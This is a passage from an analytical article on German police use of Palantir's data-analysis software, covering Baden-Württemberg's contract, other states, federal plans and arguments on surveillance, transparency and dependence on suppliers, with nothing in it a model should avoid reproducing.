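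Palantir had disputed the reasoning behind such decisions before the award. When Biselli, Kurz and their partners sent it questions in the autumn, the company answered that sovereignty should depend on who controls the data, the decisions and the mission, not just on the supplier's nationality. That argument was already becoming less persuasive elsewhere in Europe. In June 2026 the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, had announced that France would develop its own systems with the domestic firm ChapsVision instead of continuing with Palantir.

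### Baden-Württemberg

Baden-Württemberg's government signed the contract for its own version of VeRA before the police act allowed anyone to use the software. The contract is worth 25 million euros and runs until 2030. Parliament was still discussing the draft law when the GFF submitted its opinion in August 2025, and passed the law in November.

netzpolitik.org reported that the Greens, who led the government, had agreed to the law as part of a political trade. In return they got an enlargement of the Black Forest National Park. The site credits this to information from the public broadcaster SWR, so it is second-hand. The site also drew attention to an "experimentation clause" in the act, which in its reading opens police data to commercial companies. This got less attention than Palantir's name, although it could outlast the contract.

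Baden-Württemberg tried to address the fear that data might leak to Palantir with a clause in its contract. A citizen had petitioned the state parliament to disclose the contract, keep Gotham out of the state and write a solution that uses less data into the police act. He also wanted open-source software for critical infrastructure. According to the reply, which the Landtag Baden-Württemberg published, Palantir promised in the contract that the software and its updates would contain no functions for the unwanted transfer or manipulation of data. The clause gives the state a claim against the company if Palantir breaks that promise, but the state would need its own technical checks to notice a breach.

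Resistance grew inside the governing party. In July 2026 the Green members in the state voted in a ballot titled "Stop Palantir, immediately!" According to netzpolitik.org, an overwhelming majority wanted to cancel the contract at once. Regional media reported the result on 29 July, including LKZ's *Urabstimmung* (2026), which noted that Greens had opposed the software from the start. The state government under Cem Özdemir, a Green, kept the contract despite the vote.

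netzpolitik.org was not impressed by the members either. It wrote that they were demanding anything but a fundamental change of course, since the ballot was about the supplier and left the police's power to analyse data alone. The site had made the same complaint about the party in North Rhine-Westphalia. On the wording of the ballot it has a point, and the Celonis award shows that a government can fulfil such a demand without touching the law.

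In July, the Social Democrats asked the state parliament to leave the contract immediately and lost the vote. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Polizei-Software Gotham* reported that the debate left questions about costs and the timetable unanswered. The governing coalition of Greens and Christian Democrats wants to find a European alternative by 2030. According to Monroy, the state's data protection commissioner, Tobias Keber, considers using the software questionable despite the contract.

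Monroy also counts Baden-Württemberg among the states that use Palantir's software, but the state had not yet started using it. On 3 December 2026, Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Trotz NRW-Ausstieg* reported that the system was due to be ready for operation before the end of the year, while the state was examining alternatives.

### Saxony-Anhalt, Saxony, Thuringia and Berlin

Other states have passed or drafted similar powers, often together with AI cameras and face search, and netzpolitik.org has followed most of them closely. In Saxony-Anhalt, it first reported that the interior committee had approved the bill unchanged, then, on the day of the final vote, that important criticisms remained "despite improvements". The summaries don't say when those improvements were made. In Saxony, Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and the left-populist BSW passed a much stricter police act in the middle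 of 2026, despite protests from football fans, the Social Democrats' own youth wing and the state's data protection commissioner. The draft had included Palantir-type data analysis. Thuringia's draft includes it too, but the opposition party Die Linke may be able to stop the law there, and young lawyers have started a campaign against it. In Berlin, the Greens and Die Linke have asked the state's constitutional court to review the new police act, including its clause on automated data analysis. Members of parliament can request such a review without showing that the law affects them personally, unlike the complainants in the GFF's cases.

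### The federal plans

The federal government has been arguing about the same software for years. Under Nancy Faeser, the interior ministry decided against "Bundes-VeRA", a federal version of the Bavarian system. The Christian Democrats, then in opposition, introduced a motion to revise that decision. The GFF gave an opinion on the motion in April 2024. According to the Humanist Union (Humanistische Union), the governing parties of the time could not agree on a new legal basis.

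Faeser's successor, Alexander Dobrindt, wants the power for both the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. Soon after taking office, he had only declined to rule out Palantir. By March 2026, he had spoken in favour of buying its software, and his ministry had justified this with the threat from terrorist and criminal groups, according to *Zum möglichen Einsatz der Software der Firma Palantir bei der Bundespolizei* (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026), a parliamentary question by members of the far-right AfD. The question is an official document, but its description of the minister's position comes from the opposition.

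In April 2026 the GFF commented on draft bills from two ministries. The interior ministry's drafts would strengthen digital investigative powers, and the justice ministry's draft would change the Code of Criminal Procedure. Together they would cover both preventing crimes and investigating past ones. Thirteen organisations, including Amnesty International, Pro Asyl and an association of judges, signed a joint statement against what the Humanist Union called a "Lex Palantir".

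In *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, Rohrbach (2026) objects that the drafts do nothing to stop officers from searching all the data to find one item. She also finds no answers in them on discrimination, human control or effective legal protection. The Federal Constitutional Court left some of these questions open in 2023, so the federal legislature cannot simply copy the answers from its judgment.

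These drafts are easy to confuse with the new Federal Police Act, which is a separate law. In July 2026 a comment on netzpolitik.org reported that the Bundestag had approved AI cameras at railway stations. However, the vote had gone wrong, and the Bundestag had to repeat it. *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (Hausding, 2026) dates the final vote to 25 September. This time the bill got the necessary majority, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, also approved it, as *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* reported.

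That act most likely does not include the power to analyse data across databases. The government introduced the bill before the interior ministry's drafts on data analysis came out in April, and netzpolitik.org describes the late additions to the bill as video surveillance. On 31 August, Rohrbach still described automated data analysis as a plan, and netzpolitik.org wrote in a commentary that further surveillance tools were to follow. As of early December 2026, the federal police forces still appear to have no specific legal power for such analysis.

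## What is netzpolitik.org's case against the practice, and what do its opponents answer?

In *Das Problem heißt nicht nur Palantir* ("The problem is not only called Palantir"), its 2025 article on the complaint against Bavaria, netzpolitik.org objects mainly to the merging and secret screening of police data, not to the supplier. To support this, the site argues in its reporting that the systems search people who are under no suspicion, that police use them for lesser crimes than ministers suggest, that outsiders cannot check how they work, and that the states become dependent on a US company.

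The site's commentary, such as *Einer Demokratie unwürdig* ("Unworthy of a democracy"), rejects such tools altogether. The four arguments don't require that conclusion, since each could also support a stricter law or a better contract.

### People who are not under suspicion

"People end up in police databases quite quickly," the GFF lawyer Franziska Görlitz told heise online. She was referring to witnesses and people who give the police a tip, and she warned that the software alone could make someone a target. In another interview with heise online, she said journalists and defence lawyers were at particular risk because their work regularly puts them in contact with people under investigation. Suppose a lawyer has phoned six clients, all suspected of dealing drugs. A network diagram would put her at the centre of the group, and an officer who doesn't know her profession might mistake her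 for its organiser.

In their opinion for the Chaos Computer Club, Kurz and colleagues cite research by reporters from the public broadcasters NDR and WDR, who found that after the 2023 judgment Hesse only hid certain results from the roughly 2,000 officers with access. Hesse did not reduce the amount of data in its system, and the software continued to process the data. The opinion also describes a newer source of data, psychiatric clinics in Hesse, which must tell the police before they release a patient confined as a danger to others and must pass on the information needed to assess the risk. Kurz and colleagues want the law to keep all health data out of the analysis.

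The states reply that an entry in the system has no consequences for most people, and the Federal Constitutional Court partly agreed. The states also point to access controls. Another reply is that police sometimes solve a case through a bystander's record, such as a number plate that a neighbour wrote down. If the law excluded everything about witnesses, the police would lose such leads.

In *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, Botta (2026) argues that the serious interference happens before any search, when police put suspects, victims, witnesses and uninvolved people into one permanent pool. He considers the laws unconstitutional for this reason alone, because they set neither time limits nor thresholds for storing the data. His claim about time limits is slightly too broad for Hesse, which normally limits phone traffic data to two years and carries over deletions from the original databases.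 His point about thresholds is harder to answer, because a witness to a bicycle theft enters the pool as easily as a murder suspect. Bergemann and Kinz advise controlling the interference through the choice of data. A state could apply this advice by leaving witnesses out of the automatic feed and letting officers add them by hand in a particular case, as Bavaria already does with data from seized phones.

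### From terrorism to property crime

Politicians usually justify the software by citing serious threats such as terrorist attacks. heise online's *Palantir* reports that the Bavarian police used VeRA almost a hundred times between September 2024 and mid-May 2025. It contrasts more than twenty of these uses, a little over a fifth, with that justification and notes that police used the software even for property crimes. Those twenty or so uses may not all have concerned property crimes.

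These figures weaken the claim that VeRA is a tool against terrorism, but they do not show that the police broke the law. Property crimes can be very serious. Gangs that rob cash machines in Germany often blow them open, which endangers everyone who lives in the building. Under the 2023 judgment, the police may also use a less intrusive search against crimes of considerable weight, so a series of burglaries may justify that kind of search but not a more intrusive one. To settle the question, the ministry would have to publish the offence, the legal basis and the type of search for each use.

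Hesse uses its system far more often. Kurz and colleagues cite 15,000 uses a year, or about 60 per working day, and conclude that Hessendata has become an everyday tool. Bavaria, with about twice as many inhabitants, used VeRA fewer than three times a week, although that count includes the pilot phase and the two states may count differently. The conclusion about Hesse is plausible, but it is less clear that use is spreading, because the state had already told the court in 2022 that there were around 14,000 cases a year.

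### What outsiders can check

The Society for Civil Rights calls the algorithms behind such software a "black box" because it is unclear exactly how they make connections. Bavaria's VeRA partly addresses this by logging every merger. The police should therefore be able to trace a wrong link, but people outside the police can't check this for themselves.

The rules in Hesse are weaker, according to Kurz and colleagues. The police must log who opens the system, but not what the software does with the data. The head of the authority can also order "substantial changes", which may include new methods of analysis and new data sources. The state's data protection commissioner is consulted beforehand, but he can hardly tell what an update does if the supplier treats the code as a trade secret. Kurz and colleagues want the police to record at least which version was running at the time and with what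 settings, because a court would need to know both to find out why the software had linked two people.

The best reply to the charge of opacity is that the Fraunhofer Institute SIT, a public research institute for IT security, checked the source code in Bavaria. According to an interior ministry answer published by the Bayerischer Landtag, testing began in mid-November 2022 without real data, and the police added real data in March 2023, after the institute had finished. A check like this can look for hidden functions, such as one that secretly sends data to the manufacturer, and the ministry was evidently satisfied with the result.

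Kurz and colleagues object that the institute examined the software only once, that Palantir has very probably changed it significantly since then, and that the report isn't public. The check also gave no estimate of how often the software produces false matches. Bavaria could easily repeat the check every year, since at the same price of 430,000 euros it would cost less than a tenth of what the state pays Palantir annually. To measure error rates, the police would have to run the software on records for which they already know the right answer, because reading the code doesn't show how often it confuses two men with the same name and date of birth. In Hesse, as far as the public knows, nobody has examined the source code.

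The problem also affects parliaments. Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, points out that a government must answer to parliament for what its authorities do, and that it can only do so if it knows enough about the software they use. A minister who relies on the supplier's description cannot really take responsibility for what he passes on.

### Dependence on a US company

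A state that stops using Palantir keeps its original police records, because the software works with copies, but it may lose much of what officers have built with them. Kurz and colleagues explain that closed data formats and interfaces make links and trained AI models difficult to transfer to another program. They quote the chief digital officer of the Hesse police, who warned of a "large capability gap" without Palantir's help.

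In March 2026 they told the court that leaving Palantir in the medium term was hardly feasible in practice. North Rhine-Westphalia chose Celonis eight months later, so that prediction looks too pessimistic, but the state still has to make the switch work.

The second part of the argument concerns foreign access to the data, and the main evidence comes from Switzerland. Republik (2025), a Swiss online magazine, and the research collective WAV filed 59 requests for official documents. *UK Government Urged to Review Palantir Contracts After Swiss Security Report* (Abdullahi, 2025) summarises the results: Palantir courted the Swiss federal authorities and the army for seven years and received at least nine rejections. An internal report warned that US government bodies, including intelligence services, could gain access to sensitive military data. netzpolitik.org covered this under the headline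 *Palantir-Software hat verheerende Risiken* ("Palantir software has devastating risks") and asked why the software should be good enough for German police if the Swiss considered it too risky.

The Swiss assessment is good evidence because the army wrote it for its own decision, not for a campaign. But it describes what could happen to military secrets, not a leak found in a running system. The German installations also have protections, such as Bavaria's ban on remote access, so the risk is smaller than the headline suggests. Data could still leave through a manipulated update or through Palantir's employees on site. Republik also found that Zurich had become an important location for Palantir and that Swiss business promotion agencies did not share the army's reservations.

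*Palantirs Geschäfte in Europa*, netzpolitik.org's part of a 2026 cross-border investigation led by the Dutch platform Follow the Money, describes a growing number of governments distancing themselves from Palantir. Thomas Daum, a vice admiral in the German armed forces, said he could not imagine giving industry employees access to national data. Germany's domestic intelligence agency has reportedly chosen a French system, according to DW's *German intelligence offices snub US-owned Palantir software* (2026). The investigation also reports an exception to this trend in Britain, by far Palantir's largest government customer in Europe. Britain had spent about £198 million on a data platform for its health service by March 2026, and its defence ministry signed a new £240 million contract in December 2025.

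Palantir replies that control matters more than the supplier's nationality, which is a reasonable standard. A German company with remote access to police servers could be a greater risk than an American one without it. But by that standard the German states are only partly sovereign, because they control the data and decide what to search for, while Palantir controls how the program develops.

### "Dragnet" and "surveillance AI"

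Some of the site's terms imply functions that the states are not known to have activated. The photo caption for *Keine Palantir-Konkurrenz in Sicht* ("No competition for Palantir in sight") is *Rasterfahndung*, a dragnet search, and Kurz spoke to DW of a "Palantir dragnet investigation". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police carried out dragnet searches of student and residents' registers to find young Muslim men. Hesse and Bavaria describe a different procedure, in which an officer starts with a name, a phone number or an object and searches mainly police records. The comparison works better as a warning about what a broadly worded law would permit.

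The site has also written of *Überwachungs-KI wie Palantir*, "surveillance AI like Palantir". This label did not fit the assurances Hesse and Bavaria gave in 2022. It has become more defensible in Hesse since the state lifted its restrictions on AI and wrote in the explanation of the law that AI should extend what Hessendata can do. Kurz and colleagues treat Hessendata as an AI system, but they rely largely on this law and on Palantir's advertising for Gotham, neither of which establishes which functions the police actually use.

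The label also has a legal argument behind it. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, writes that such tools regularly count as high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on them. Under the act's recitals, programs that only carry out rules written by people do not count as AI, and Bavaria describes how VeRA merges data in almost exactly these terms. Whether VeRA is legally AI therefore depends on technical details that are not public.

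### The police case for the software

Police forces do have a problem with scattered data. Blätter quotes a 2025 report by the Initiative für einen handlungsfähigen Staat, a reform initiative, which found that police and intelligence databases are not sufficiently connected. "This deficiency is lamented after every attack," the report states, and little has changed so far. In 2019 the federal and state governments agreed on a fund of 300 million euros for modern police IT, and their joint programme P20 is supposed to combine the many systems into one network. According to Verfassungsblog's *Palantir und digitale Souveränität* (2026), the police have complicated IT that has grown over many years and are under pressure to analyse data faster, so a finished product is attractive even if it creates a new dependence.

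Speed is probably the best argument for the software. In its reply to a petition, which the Landtag Baden-Württemberg published, the state said that in urgent situations its police could hardly do adequate research in a reasonable time, even with many staff. For example, if someone threatens a school shooting from an unknown phone number, that number might appear in an old report about a domestic dispute. The report might also contain a name, and the weapons register might list a pistol under that name. An officer who has to search each system separately may find this after an hour, while a joint search could find it in a minute. The objection that the software also searches witnesses' records is much weaker in this kind of emergency.

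Access controls are a better argument for the platform than critics usually admit. A platform with user groups, written reasons for searches and logs can be easier to supervise than officers who search several old programs and phone colleagues for the rest, but only if the logs record enough and someone regularly reads them.

The cash-machine case, which a Hesse official presented to the Federal Constitutional Court in 2022, shows a real but fairly modest benefit. An analyst with the data from the suspect's navigation device, a map and a list of crime scenes could have found the same links, though more slowly. Baden-Württemberg makes the stronger claim that the experience of Bavaria, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia shows the software finds connections that manual work misses. A few good examples would make this believable but would not show how often it happens.

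Hesse justified its system by citing the NSU, which is an even weaker argument. The group murdered people in several states, but Hessendata mainly links Hesse's own databases. Officers can only request data from elsewhere once they suspect a connection, and the NSU investigators didn't suspect one.

No published study appears to measure the benefit of these systems against ordinary investigation. Kurz and colleagues told the court that, as far as is publicly known, nobody has evaluated Hesse's system or done academic research on it during its years of use, and that anecdotes about successful searches are no substitute. A comparison would not be very difficult. Two teams could work on the same closed cases, one with the software and one without, while researchers record how long each team takes, which links it finds and how many innocent people it wrongly considers suspicious. Bavaria used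 its system fewer than a hundred times in the first months, so it could have examined every use.

The lack of figures also weakens the critics' case. Without error rates, nobody can say how often the software casts suspicion on the wrong person, and most of the harms that the site and the GFF describe are risks rather than documented cases. They can reply, with some justification, that people rarely learn that the police have analysed their data. But a state that wants to keep such a far-reaching power is much better placed to collect the evidence than the people whose data it searches.

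### Would a German supplier solve the problem?

North Rhine-Westphalia's change from Palantir to Celonis is a good test of the claim that the problem is the analysis and not the company. The argument about bystanders still fully applies, because nothing suggests that the new program will search fewer people's data. The argument about lesser crimes also still applies, because the police act determines when officers may search. Police might even use the software more if a German product makes it less controversial.

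How opaque the software is depends on the contract. Celonis can protect its source code as a trade secret, just as Palantir does, and Kurz and colleagues warned that a European supplier would cause the police similar problems. Even if the police control the servers, they do not necessarily have the right to inspect the code or publish the results of a check.

Only the argument about dependence changes much. The risk that US authorities gain access to the data should fall considerably. The state will still depend on one company, possibly for seven years, and Kurz and colleagues note that a supplier's priorities can change when it gets new owners. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff argue in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates* (2026) that digital sovereignty is a problem whatever country the supplier comes from. They say closed systems quickly become indispensable and change police work from within,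 because they remove bureaucratic obstacles that also serve as controls. For example, when an officer has to ask another department for a file, a second person sees the request and can question it, but a joint search no longer involves that person.

Ulrich Kelber, a former federal data protection commissioner, gives more weight to the supplier's origin. In *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*, Kelber (2026) describes power shifting from citizens to the state and from the state to private companies, in the worst case companies outside Europe. He calls for open systems that independent experts can check and that are subject only to European law. A German supplier can meet the last condition fairly easily, but the police would have to insist on openness and independent checks. Kurz and colleagues want the law itself to require independent open-source software, if states are to use automated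 data analysis at all.

netzpolitik.org's central claim is therefore mostly right. It is the article's summary that goes a little too far when it treats Palantir as a side issue, because the Swiss assessment describes a risk that really does depend on the supplier. The headline, with its "not only", is more accurate. Public opinion is harder to read. The site reported on a survey under the headline *Mehr als zwei Drittel lehnen Palantir ab* ("More than two thirds reject Palantir"), but the survey was about the US company's software, so it does not reveal how many of those people would object to the same searches with a program from Munich.
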